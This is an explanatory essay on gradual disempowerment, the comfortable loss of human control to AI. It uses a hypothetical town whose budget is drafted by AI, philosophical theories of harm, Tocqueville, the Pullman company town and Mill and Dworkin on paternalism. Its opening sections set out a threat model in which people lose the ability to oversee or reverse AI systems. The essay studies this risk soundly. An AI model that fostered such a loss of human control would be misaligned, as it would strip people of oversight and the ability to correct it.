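# Losing control to AI while life gets more comfortable

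## What it means to lose control without feeling worse off

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, with no sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper in AI safety, the study of how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some versions end in poverty or worse. In the comfortable version, incomes, services and daily life improve while people lose influence, so they have little to complain about.

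In a hypothetical example, a town of 30,000 people buys an AI system to draft its annual budget. In the first year, the finance office checks the draft line by line and finds two mistakes. By the third year it finds none, and the council passes the draft after an hour of discussion. Potholes get filled sooner, the library opens on Sundays and the local tax falls a little. The finance director retires in year six, and the council sees no need to replace her. After ten years, the council still votes on the budget every spring, as the law requires, but nobody in the town government could draft one or say what would go wrong if they changed a line.

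Whether the town is better off depends on what one measures. Its material welfare has risen, as an outsider would measure it by income, goods, services, health and safety. Felt welfare, meaning how well people say or feel their lives are going, has probably risen too. Control has fallen, if it means the power to decide an outcome or to reverse a decision made by someone or something else.

The yearly vote makes that last judgement less obvious. The council can formally reject the draft, but if it does so in March, it has no budget in April. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Suppose the next town uses the same software but also pays two accountants to write their own budget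 every other year. That town has delegated just as much but lost far less control, because it still has people who can write a budget without the software.

The invented town's position is also milder than the one that worries Sienicki and Sienicki. They use "permanent human disempowerment" only for a lasting loss of both meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and any realistic way of regaining it, and they allow that this could happen amid material prosperity. A single town can hire an accountant from elsewhere, which a whole country in the same position might not be able to do.

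*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes people losing control to AI through small decisions that look sensible because each one saves time or money, while switching the systems off keeps getting harder. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, gives a similar account in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He thinks people might experience the loss as convenience or relief, and might lack the skills to use control by the time they wanted it back. Both accounts describe how such a loss could happen, but neither measures an actual one.

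### Three claims that can come apart

Anyone who finds the town worrying is probably making three claims at once:

- Control is falling.
- The loss harms people who do not feel it.
- Comfort makes the loss harder to notice.

Losing control to AI without feeling worse off would differ from slow violence, Rob Nixon's term for gradual, dispersed harm that people usually do not see as violence. Pollution and drought also do their harm gradually, but they eventually leave some people ill or hungry.

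A reader can easily accept one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose the council announces its plan, the local paper covers it for months, and the residents decide that budgeting is dull work they are glad to be rid of. The supplier is always reliable. The residents now have less control, but it is doubtful that the change harmed anyone, and comfort didn't hide the loss, because everyone knew about it.

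The claim about harm is conditional, so it can be true in a town that has given up no control. Residents with a fully staffed finance office may be right to think that losing it would be bad for them whether or not they felt it. They may also be comfortable people who would notice the loss within a week. The claim about comfort concerns attention. Satisfied residents might well read the council minutes less than angry ones do, even in a town where the minutes contain nothing worth finding and losing control would have done no damage.

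Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. To find out whether control is falling, someone has to look at who drafts the budget, how often anybody changes it and who could write a different one. This evidence can't show that the loss is bad for anyone, because that depends on a view about what makes a life go well. Testing the claim about comfort means comparing how soon people notice a loss that hurts with how soon they notice a similar loss that doesn't.

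If comfort hides a loss of control, a town that has lost control should be quiet, but so should a town that has lost nothing. Boudreaux tells RAND that he sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. That is a sensible habit for one person deciding when to double-check a recommendation. But convenience is close to worthless as evidence about a society, because treating it as a warning sign would make every satisfied population suspect.

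### What could make the loss a harm

The argument depends mostly on what "harm" means, and philosophers disagree about that in ways that change whether the town counts as harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to good as a means to something else. It sorts theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

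Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, the town's loss of control harms nobody by itself, and the Sunday library hours are a gain. John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others in quality, and one could argue that governing oneself is among the higher ones. But the loss of control would still harm residents only if they stopped having that pleasure, and most of them had never drawn up a budget.

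The town resembles the thought experiment behind the best-known objection to hedonism. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she valued most, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing she was on it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain way, not just have the experience of it. The residents who vote each spring and believe they are running their town are on a very weak version of this machine. Hedonists reply that people who care about real achievements for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so hedonism can explain why the distaste for the machine is so strong and why it is a good thing to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the usual quick dismissal of hedonism unsound for this reason, and Nozick's machine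 alone doesn't settle whether the town's residents are worse off.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that what they desire actually happens. If a resident wants her town to govern itself and wrongly believes that it does, the loss of control harms her even though she doesn't notice it. It doesn't harm a neighbour who only wanted the bins emptied, because that desire is still fulfilled.

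This gets harder once the arrangement begins to shape what people want. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Under a theory that simply adds up fulfilled desires, each dose improves the addict's life. A town that needs its budget system a little more each year, and gets it, accumulates fulfilled desires in much the same way. The encyclopedia also describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and may now leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he stays. A resident born in year five, who has never seen a council write a budget, is in a similar position.

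Many desire theorists respond that what counts is what a person would want if she knew all the facts. That helps less than it seems to because, according to the encyclopedia, the person must also actually have the desire. On a desire theory, giving the monk a garden that he would want if he were better informed, but doesn't want now, does him no good. By the same reasoning, giving the budget back to a generation that doesn't want it would not benefit them.

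Objective list theories name things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge and friendship. Some philosophers include autonomy, understood as the informed and reflective living of one's own life. These theories seem well suited to support the view that a painless loss of control is still a harm, but autonomy in this sense doesn't cover control over something shared, such as a town budget. A resident who only had one vote among thousands may be running her own life exactly as she did before. To count the town's loss as a harm, the list needs a separate entry for a share in collective self-government, and somebody has to argue for including it.

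Critics call objective lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither like nor want them. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. But under that theory, contented residents who don't care about control are again no worse off for losing it. Accepting an objective list also doesn't justify interference, since someone can consistently believe that the residents have made their lives worse and that nobody may override their choice.

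Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, offered a narrower account, meant for deciding what the law may forbid. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and says that a person has an interest in whatever he has a stake in. Whether someone has been harmed does not depend on how he feels. Feinberg describes a man who spends thirty years building an institution. A month before the man's death, it collapses and he is publicly disgraced, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it hardly controversial that the man has suffered grievous harm. He says the same of someone whose reputation a slanderer ruins in a distant part of the country without the victim ever finding out.

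So Feinberg can explain how losing control harms people who are unaware of the loss. But on his account, a loss harms people only if they had a stake in what they lost. The man in the story had put half his life into the thing he lost. Feinberg says that a passing wish, or even a football fan's intense hope for a win, does not give a person a stake. He applies the same rule to character, so becoming a worse person harms someone only if he already had an interest in being good. Residents who never cared about self-government would seem to lose nothing, in this sense, by growing passive.

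In Feinberg's usage, only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake can ruin a man without harming him in the legal sense. The town's case has no villain, but Feinberg allows that people can invade their own interests through negligence, and the town may have done this by letting its finance office die out.

Consent also limits the conclusion. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) connects harm with wrongdoing and the violation of rights. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* notes that his liberalism includes the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that whoever consents suffers no wrong. Residents who voted for the system therefore have little ground for complaint, though their children never voted for it.

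### Control for its own sake, and control as insurance

Feinberg divides interests into two kinds. Ulterior interests are a person's larger goals, such as raising a family or building a dream house, and they last only as long as the person wants them. Welfare interests are what people need to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Health is a welfare interest, and people have a stake in it even if they do not want it. Whether people who do not want control still have a stake in it depends on which kind of interest control is.

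If control is what Feinberg calls an ulterior interest, it stops mattering to people who stop caring about it, as a generation that has grown up comfortable may well have done. But if it is a welfare interest, they have a stake in it whether or not they care about it. Boudreaux doesn't use Feinberg's terms, but he treats control as a welfare interest when he says that agency "is the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value".

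These possibilities correspond to two reasons for minding the loss. One is that control is valuable in itself. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, defends an extreme form of this view in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025). He argues that even if an AI were cleverer than people and acted in their best interests, they would still suffer a harm that no reward could make up for. He compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well.

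Krook's main support is the example of the happy slave. Slave owners in the American South claimed that enslaved people were content, and Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This refutes the slave owners' claim about how enslaved people felt, but Krook needs to show that losing freedom harms even someone who really is content. Krook also says that captives cannot truly be happy, but if so, the comfortable loss he warns about could never be fully comfortable. His claim that no reward is enough is also very strong. A resident who lets software choose her route to work gives up a little control for a little time, and it is hard to believe that she has made a very bad trade.

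The other reason is that control serves as insurance. The town's good services depend on a supplier that might raise its prices, change the product or go bankrupt, and on a system that might go wrong in ways nobody at the town hall could detect. Feinberg writes that when A relies wholly on B's help, and that help is sure to continue while B prospers, B's prosperity becomes one of A's own welfare interests. The town, however, cannot ensure that its supplier's help will continue. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same worry on a larger scale, that citizens who live on AI-made wealth handed out by the state give the state leverage over them.

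Keeping the ability to write a budget by hand is a form of insurance, and it can be worth having even when people feel fine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a town's old, hand-made budget produces services worth 100 a year and an AI system's budget produces services worth 120. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI arrangement goes bad, after which services are worth 60. If nobody can write a budget any more, they stay at 60. By the eighth year the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, so the expected value of that year's services is 0.66 × 120 + 0.34 × 60, a little under 100. On average the town is now doing slightly worse than if it had never bought the system, yet in about two out of three such towns the residents have seen only better services. If the town could go back to its old budget after one bad year, the expected value in year eight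 would be about 112.

Insurance has the wider appeal of the two reasons. A hedonist can accept it, since bad services eventually hurt, and so can the neighbour who only cares about the bins. But its strength depends on how large the risk is. If the yearly risk fell from 5 per cent to one in a thousand, the case for keeping the finance office would nearly disappear, though the supplier's reliability would not sway someone who values control in itself. The two reasons also call for different remedies. Two accountants writing a budget that nobody reads would give the town most of the insurance it needs, but they would not satisfy a resident who thinks that the people of a town ought to run it.

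## Mild despotism and a model company town, 1840 to 1912

People worried about a comfortable loss of control long before AI. The second volume of Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, has a chapter near the end on the kind of despotism that democratic nations have to fear. Tocqueville, a French aristocrat, had toured the United States nine years earlier. He thought nobody could stop the spread of democracy and did not want anyone to try, but he wanted to know what could go wrong with it.

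### Tocqueville's argument

Tocqueville begins with the Roman emperors, who could take a man's property or his life whenever they liked. They did this to relatively few people and left most of daily life in the provinces alone. He expected a democratic despotism to reach everyone but hurt hardly anyone. He thought that equality had made manners gentler, and that a tyrant has few opportunities where no one is very rich or powerful. The new rulers would be guardians whose rule would "degrade men without tormenting them".

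Tocqueville imagines citizens who are equal and much alike, each busy getting small pleasures for himself. Their only society is their family and friends. They live next to their fellow citizens without caring what happens to them, so they have nobody to act with and little reason to act.

A government stands over these people and takes sole charge of keeping them comfortable. It provides for their security, foresees their needs, manages their main concerns and regulates how they pass on property. Tocqueville compares it to a parent, except that a parent prepares a child for adulthood and this government tries to keep its people children. It works for their happiness, but only if it alone may provide that happiness and decide what it consists of. As the government takes over more tasks, people have less use for their own free choice and exercise it less often.

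The government also covers society with small, complicated, uniform rules, which seldom force anyone to act but constantly hold people back. Tocqueville would even think freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, if people could have one without the other. Demands for obedience in great matters affect a few people now and then, while small demands affect everyone every day. No small demand is worth a fight, so people give way each time, until they stop exercising their will at all.

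Tocqueville doesn't think elections solve this. People want to be led and also to stay free, and electing their guardian lets them feel they have both. They come out of their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then go back to it. He grants that this is much better than an unelected master, but he finds it hard to see how people who have given up running their own affairs could choose their rulers well. The invented town with the AI-drafted budget has the same problem on a small scale.

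Tocqueville's citizens know roughly what is happening to them. They take comfort in having picked their guardians, and often see the arrangement as a benefit. He argues that people can lose control and be harmed by it even if they don't mind, because they slowly lose the ability to think, feel and act for themselves. He says much less about comfort hiding the loss. John Stuart Mill later built the worry about losing these abilities into his case against paternalism.

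### His remedies and his evidence

Tocqueville did not want a weak state. He thought the government of a democratic people had to be active and powerful, and in the next chapter he looks for ways to stop it from abusing its strength:

- Local bodies of private citizens should do part of the administrative work, and voters should elect some of the officials, so that these do not depend on the central government for their jobs.
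- Citizens should form associations, whether political, commercial or scientific, that are strong enough to resist the government as a great nobleman once could.
- A free press should let a single mistreated person appeal to the whole nation.
- Independent courts should hear complaints from even the humblest citizen.
- Everyone should respect private rights and formal procedures, since procedures slow down the strong and give the weak time to look around.

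The press and the courts are weak safeguards against a loss that nobody feels. Tocqueville partly recognizes this when he remarks that judges must wait for someone to ask for their help. A person who knows he has been wronged can ask, but contented people do not sue, and they have no grievance to take to a newspaper. Local bodies and associations are better suited to such a loss because they keep people in practice at running things whether or not anyone is unhappy.

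Tocqueville had some evidence that governments were centralising, and he says most European rulers had already used democratic habits to extend their power. He had no evidence for what he thought would follow. He admits that his contemporaries will find "no prototype" of this oppression in their memories, and that he can't find a name for it. In his preface, he describes his task as pointing out dangers "from afar". In the chapter, he gives no example of a people who became unable to manage their affairs because a kind government had managed them too long.

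Tocqueville also did not expect the arrangement to last. He called a constitution that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else a "short-lived monster", and thought the nation would tire of it and either build freer institutions or submit to a single master. He also thought that people in democracies were naturally impatient with regulation and would keep finding new ways to resist it. His forecast is therefore less bleak than the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki discuss.

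### Pullman, Illinois, in good times

About forty years later, in the early 1880s, George Pullman's Palace Car Company, which made and ran railway sleeping cars, built an entire town for its workers on the prairie ten miles from Chicago. The town had a good deal in common with Tocqueville's picture, though its guardian was a company that nobody had elected. The fullest account of the town in good times is Richard Ely's *Pullman*, which Harper's Magazine printed in February 1885. Ely, an economist, had spent ten days there, and he gives the population as 8,203 in September 1884.

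He admired the housing. Even the most basic flats had running water and gas. A five-room cottage rented for $17 a month, and many of the town's mechanics earned $2.50 or $2.75 a day. He estimated that rents were about three-fifths of those in Chicago. The company paved the streets, trimmed the lawns and piped the sewage to a farm that made a profit. It built a theatre with 800 seats, a library with 6,000 books and a covered arcade of shops. Workers with temporary injuries usually got full pay. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of Hyde Park, the surrounding municipality, though a new town full of working-age people would have had few deaths anyway. Unskilled labourers, perhaps a quarter of the population, did less well. They earned $1.30 a day, crowded into the cheapest flats and struggled once they had paid the rent.

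Ely also recorded who decided what:

- **Homes.** The company owned every building and every piece of land, and it could end a lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason.
- **Streets, fire service and the local census.** Company officers ran them. When one of them wanted a census, he told a subordinate to take one.
- **Schools.** Residents elected the trustees, but all except one of the members of the school board were officers of the company or of other firms with Pullman's name.
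- **Shops, alcohol and plays.** Shops could open only in the arcade and the market house, the only bar was in the company's hotel, and the company tried to keep immoral plays out of the theatre.
- **Clubs and charities.** When several men wanted to insure one another against accidents, the authorities frowned on the idea and it went no further. They also discouraged a woman from founding a charity for the poor, in case people got the impression that Pullman had any.

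George Pullman described the town differently when he testified to the federal commission that investigated the strike of 1894. In Pullman and Wickes's *The Strike at Pullman*, he says that the company never had municipal powers, that the residents lived under the ordinances of Hyde Park and later Chicago, and that the company was simply their landlord. He may well have been right about the law, but in practice the company made the decisions. Ely could find no Pullman resident among Hyde Park's trustees or officers who was not also an officer of the Pullman companies.

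Ely thought George Pullman deserved high honour for what he had built, but still called the town "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". Its residents got none of the practice in self-government that Americans got from a New England town meeting. He wanted the company to let elected committees of workers manage the town, as a manufacturer in Guise, France, already did. He also argued, more practically, that no class of people is fit to hold unlimited power, because sooner or later they come under pressure and abuse it.

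Ely, an outside observer, described the loss of control in print nine years before the residents rebelled. The residents had noticed it too, and much of his evidence came from them. They complained to him about the company's "monopoly", and one woman said that living there was like camping out. But in ten days he found no one willing to criticise the town in print under their own name. Men thought that company spies were watching them. Ely got people talking by taking his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have buttons replaced, apparently as a pretext.

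Fear of losing a job and a home explains this silence better than comfort does. Ely says that some people who left dissatisfied came back because they missed what they had got used to, so comfort probably helped to keep them in the town. But it seems to have misled visitors rather than residents. Labour officials from several states inspected the town in September 1884, and the state bureaus of labor statistics published a report on its conditions. Iowa's labour commissioner included it in his state's *First Biennial Report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics*, where he called Pullman "the ideal as well as the real home for working men and women". Ely says that anyone who hurried through and looked only at the material comforts would come away very pleased.

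### The strike of 1894

The pressure that Ely had warned about came with the depression of 1893. Railways cancelled their orders, and by November the Pullman shops, which had averaged about 4,500 workers the year before, employed fewer than 1,100. The company cut wages so it could bid low for new work, and by April 1894 it had nearly 3,300 people on the payroll, many of them working reduced hours. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* puts the average wage cut at about 25 per cent. The company did not reduce its managers' salaries or its tenants' rents.

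One worker whose case came before the commission earned $345.68 in a year when he worked little more than half the normal hours. A five-room cottage at the rent Ely recorded would have cost him $204. Employees' savings in the Pullman bank fell from about $582,000 in July 1893 to $423,000 in May 1894.

The company said it had taken contracts at a loss to keep people in work. Thomas Wickes, its second vice-president, put the net loss on the bids it won between August 1893 and May 1894 at $52,069, not counting wear on the machinery or interest on capital. The United States Strike Commission thought the company had kept running mainly for its own benefit, to stop its plant rusting, keep competitors out and keep the rents coming in. According to the commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, total wages fell from about $7.2 million in the year to July 1893 to $4.5 million in the next, while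 dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million. Wickes's reported loss was less than 2 per cent of that year's dividends, so it is hard to believe the company had no choice about the rents.

The commission also disagreed with Ely about the rents. It found them 20 to 25 per cent higher than those for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns, leaving aside the town's beauty and sanitation. Both figures could be fair, because Ely had made his comparison nine years earlier and had taken everything into account. The commissioners remarked that visitors admired the town's appearance but that it had little money value to employees, "especially when they lack bread".

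In March 1894 large numbers of the workers joined the new American Railway Union, and on 7 May a committee of about forty asked Wickes to restore the old wages. He refused but promised to investigate their other complaints. The Newberry Library's *In the Shops* says that managers then fired three members of the committee and that 3,000 workers walked out on 11 May. The company laid off the 600 who had not joined them and kept the shops shut until August. A group of prominent Chicago citizens twice urged arbitration, but the company replied that there was nothing to arbitrate. George Pullman reasoned that he knew he was losing money on the contracts and that no third party's opinion could change that.

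The union's members then refused to move any train with a Pullman car, which disrupted rail traffic between the states. The strike failed after President Cleveland sent in the army and a federal court ordered the union to stop. The union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to jail for ignoring the order.

During these months people said openly what they had told Ely in private. In a statement in *The Pullman Strike and Boycott (June, 1894)*, the strikers complained that the company charged them $2.25 for gas that cost 75 cents in Hyde Park, and that one man owned their houses, schools and churches. They said that when they took their grievances to him, he told them they were all his "children". Debs attacked the whole idea of the model town. In a speech on 16 May, quoted in the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, he likened Pullman's paternalism to a slaveholder's interest in his slaves.

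Dependence on the company therefore became a public issue only once the comfort had failed. It is less clear how much the failure of comfort caused this. The union had existed only since June 1893, so the workers gained an organisation to speak for them at almost the same time as they lost pay. Nor was the strike purely a tenants' revolt. George Pullman testified that only a third of the shop employees, or about 1,100 people, rented from the company, so more than half of the 3,000 strikers must have lived elsewhere. Those people had lost pay too, and most of them were probably striking over it. However, the commission pointed out that fear of losing work kept people in company housing, because everyone supposed that tenants would get preference when work was short.

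The commission's recommendations dealt more with bargaining than with town ownership. In the conclusions printed in Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*, it urged employers to recognise unions, consult their workers and accept conciliation and arbitration. Illinois's attorney general took the company to court over its ownership of the town, and in 1898 the state's supreme court held that the company's charter did not allow it to own a town and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for its business. Tocqueville had counted on courts to protect people in the residents' position, but the residents had not brought this case, and the company lost it on a point of corporate law.

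### Addams on the benevolent employer

Jane Addams ran Hull House, a centre in a poor district of Chicago that offered classes and help to its neighbours, and she had watched the strike from close by. She interpreted it in a speech called "A Modern Lear", which she first gave in March 1896 (Library of America, 2022) and which appeared in the magazine *Survey* in November 1912 (Shields, 2017, which reprints it). In Shakespeare's play, King Lear demands that his daughters declare their love for him before he divides his kingdom among them, and he disowns the youngest, Cordelia, when she will not flatter him. Addams thought that George Pullman had treated his workers in much the same way.

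She accepts that he honestly wanted, at first, to give them good surroundings. But he decided what they needed without asking them. By her account, he also required the town to return at least 4 per cent, so rents stayed fixed while wages moved with trade, and in a bad year wages were bound to fall behind rents. (Pullman gave the target as 6 per cent and said the actual return had dropped to 3.82 per cent.) Goodwill could not have solved this problem unless he had been willing to give up some of the return.

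Addams spends longer on how generosity affected Pullman himself. As visitors praised the town, he came to care about its reputation and stopped judging it by what the men needed. He got used to thinking his motives were beyond reproach, so when the workers organised he could see only ingratitude. In 1885 Ely had similarly compared Pullman to Tsar Alexander II, who freed the serfs but was deeply hurt when his people wanted to govern themselves, and stopped his reforms. Neither writer could know what Pullman thought, and Addams admits that she is partly imagining it. His refusal to discuss the rents fits her account, but it would also fit a hard-headed landlord who never felt much benevolence.

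If she is right, comfort can hide a loss of control from the person who provides the comfort. The residents of Pullman knew whom they depended on, but their employer saw the parks and clean houses and concluded that they had nothing to complain about.

She thinks the town also left its people unprepared. Pullman had encouraged thrift, cleanliness and sobriety, and the strikers stayed sober and destroyed no property. But he had denied them the right to organise and had given them only an imitation of public life, so they had no practice in acting together when they needed it. This is close to what Tocqueville had predicted about people who stop managing their own affairs. The case is also awkward for his theory, because the same people joined a union and organised a strike within about two months.

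Addams also found some fault with the workers. She thought Cordelia had been cold to her father, and that workers who sought emancipation only for themselves, and not for their employers too, would end up repeating the cruelty of Lear's older daughters. Her remedy was for reformers to seek people's consent. They would often have to settle for less than the best plan and progress more slowly, but people would support the result. She contrasted being good "to people" with being good "with them". By that standard, even a model town with low rents and a kind owner would be unacceptable if he had never sought the residents' consent.

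E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) was the first full picture of people living in comfortable dependence on a machine. They live alone in underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, medicine and conversation with friends, and hardly anyone wants to leave. Over the generations they have lost the ability to understand the machine as a whole. When it begins to fail, the music has odd noises and the bathwater smells. People complain at first, then get used to each defect, and one woman comes to hear the noise as part of the tune. They die when the machine stops. They never rebel, because they lose their comforts a little at a time, whereas Pullman's workers lost about a quarter of their pay within nine months and went on strike.

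## Paternalism and dependency, 1859 to 2024

Nobody forces the people in Forster's story to stay underground. Dragging them to the surface for their own good would be paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's benefit. John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He also thought that people could suffer from having too much done for them, so he shared the worry about a comfortable loss of control, but he opposed forcing people to change for their own good.

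### Mill on compulsion and help

Mill held that society may restrain an adult to protect other people, but not for his own good. If a choice affects only the person who makes it, others may advise him, argue with him or avoid him. Suppose a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer may warn him but not stop him, since nobody else can judge whether he has a good enough reason to cross.

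Mill defends liberty partly because making choices develops people's judgement, which *On Liberty* compares to a muscle that grows only with use. He concedes that someone with no judgement of his own might be guided along a good path and kept from harm, but asks what such a person would be worth. He then imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He writes that exchanging even the people of his own day for these machines would be "a considerable loss". But he gives no evidence that people decline when they stop making some of their choices. They may use their judgement elsewhere, as when someone who no longer has to plan her route to work thinks about her work instead.

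Mill made an exception for slavery. English law would not enforce a contract by which someone sold himself as a slave, and Mill agreed with the law. He usually took a voluntary choice as evidence that it suited the chooser. But a slave cannot leave, so his staying does not show that slavery suits him. The slave has also given up all further use of the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. Mill concluded that freedom cannot include being "free not to be free". He thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, though ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He doubted that any contract, except one about money, should leave people with no right to withdraw.

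A person who gives up control one convenience at a time never signs a contract like the slave's. She lets a service choose her groceries, then her doctor, then her investments, and she can cancel each of them. Mill would have to treat each choice as evidence that it suits her. But by his own reasoning, her staying with a service is evidence only while she can still leave. If she has forgotten how to manage her money and nobody else offers to do it, her staying is weak evidence that the service is good for her. Mill's rule does not identify when she loses the ability to leave, and it gives nobody the right to stop her before then.

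Mill was more willing to object when a government helps people without forcing them to do anything. He thought people should often do a job themselves even if officials would do it better, because the practice educates them. His main examples were juries, local government and voluntary associations. He also warned that if the state ran the roads, railways, banks, universities and charities and employed everyone who worked in them, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature.

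Mill argued that an efficient administration would make this worse by absorbing the able people who might otherwise criticise or replace it. The Russian Tsar could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without officials. In other countries the public might replace their ruler in a revolt and find that "everything goes on much as it did before", since nobody else could do the officials' work. The council in the invented town depends on its budget software in the same way. Mill's remedy was to spread power as widely as efficiency allowed, while a central body collected information and shared it with everyone. He also wanted people outside the government to be as capable as those inside it.

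### Dworkin on consent

In *Paternalism* (1972), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin found two arguments in Mill against paternalism and thought that neither supported a complete ban on it. One is that people usually know their own interests best, so interference tends to do more harm than good. This is a factual claim, and it is sometimes false. Dworkin admitted that he neglected to fasten his own seat belt and that this was not rational. Mill himself had allowed exceptions in a passage on government intervention that Dworkin quotes. People may misjudge things that improve their character, "the want of which is least felt where the need is greatest". They may also misjudge when they make an irrevocable decision about their distant future before they have any experience of it.

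The other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person, however foolish the choice. Dworkin thought this argument stronger, but he pointed out that it can justify interference that protects a person's ability to choose later. In the slavery case, he argued, a man who freely sells himself might be right that the sale serves his interests, so the better reason to refuse him is to keep his later choices open.

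Dworkin then asked what people would consent to. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens, so they did not wrong him by keeping him tied. People rarely consent to laws so clearly. But they know that they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed, and Dworkin thought it would be rational for them to take out "social insurance policies" by letting legislators restrict them in limited ways. They would be most likely to agree when a decision is far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse, when people make it under great stress, or when they ignore a danger because it is remote.

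He attached strict conditions. The authorities must prove the danger, and they must choose the measure that restricts liberty least, even if it costs more.

Dworkin's conditions suit a single dangerous decision better than a long series of harmless ones. A legislature could hardly prove danger at the fourth of forty conveniences, when the user has lost nothing she would miss. He also remarked that even heroin might not seriously disrupt an addict's plans if a cheap and adequate supply were always available. A comfortable dependence has such a supply, so on his account whether it disrupts the user's plans would depend largely on how secure that supply is.

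The town has milder options than banning the software. It could require a year's delay before anyone dismisses the last accountant. Or, while it still has a finance office, it could bind itself as Odysseus did, with a rule that two residents must always be able to write a budget. Some protections would not be paternalistic. Dworkin's example is a forty-hour week, which all the workers may want even though each would gain by working longer while the others kept to it. Similarly, every town might want trained budget writers to exist but hope that other towns will pay to train them.

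The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the absence of consent in its definition of paternalism. By that definition, an AI helper that people chose to use is not acting paternalistically, however much it ends up deciding, but someone who took it away from them might be. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defended Mill against Dworkin. He argued that a restriction takes a decision away from a person now, even if it leaves her with more options later. He also warned against calling a choice involuntary because it is unreasonable, since even an impulsive act can express someone's settled character. A person who delegates decisions because she can't be bothered to make them may be acting in character. Stopping her would certainly take away some of her control, in order to protect control she might otherwise lose.

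### The quarrel over welfare dependency

In the United States, the idea that help weakens people became an argument about welfare. Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) blamed the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s for harming the poor. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Are we Losing Ground?* (1985), Murray thought the new rules had made it profitable for poor people to behave in ways that hurt them in the long run, and had also served "to mask these long-term losses". He was claiming that help hides the damage it does, though the people he had in mind were far from comfortable.

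Murray illustrated this with an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a child. In 1960 they do best by marrying, with Harold taking a low-paid job. By 1970 benefits are higher and the rules have changed, so they do better living together unmarried. Phyllis draws Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor single mothers, and Harold can work when he feels like it.

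Murray considered "latent poverty", the share of people who would be poor without government payments, the most damning statistic. It fell from about 33 per cent in the 1950s to 18.2 per cent in 1968, then rose to 22 per cent by 1980. In *Saving the Poor from Welfare*, published in Reason, he proposed scrapping all federal income support for people of working age and wrote that there was no real question that poor families would benefit. In the book, he soon restored unemployment insurance and agreed that hungry children should be fed.

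His critics attacked both the figures and the explanation. The Institute for Research on Poverty, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, reported several replies:

- Sheldon Danziger and Peter Gottschalk pointed out that latent poverty had fallen and risen with unemployment. They estimated that the growth of AFDC and food stamps between 1960 and 1972 would have cut work by only 2.2 hours a week.
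- Robert Greenstein objected that Murray had set his example in Pennsylvania, where benefits were higher than in other states, and had counted food stamps for the couple on welfare but not for the couple in work. In most of the country in 1970, a minimum-wage job paid better than welfare.
- David Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane found that births outside marriage were no more common in states with generous benefits. Murray answered that benefits everywhere had already passed the point at which a single woman could afford to keep her baby.

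Christopher Jencks made a simpler objection in his New York Review of Books review. He thought Harold had always been free to walk out, and that by 1970 his friends and relatives were just less likely to think he ought to marry.

Murray's critics had the stronger argument about incentives, but they agreed with him that policy should promote self-reliance in people who could work.

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon question the word "dependency" and separate four meanings. A dependent person may rely on someone else for a living, lack a separate legal identity, live under an outside ruling power, or have a needy and weak-willed character. In preindustrial England, where anyone who worked for wages was a dependent, the word mostly meant subordination. It carried no personal shame because nearly everyone was subordinate to someone.

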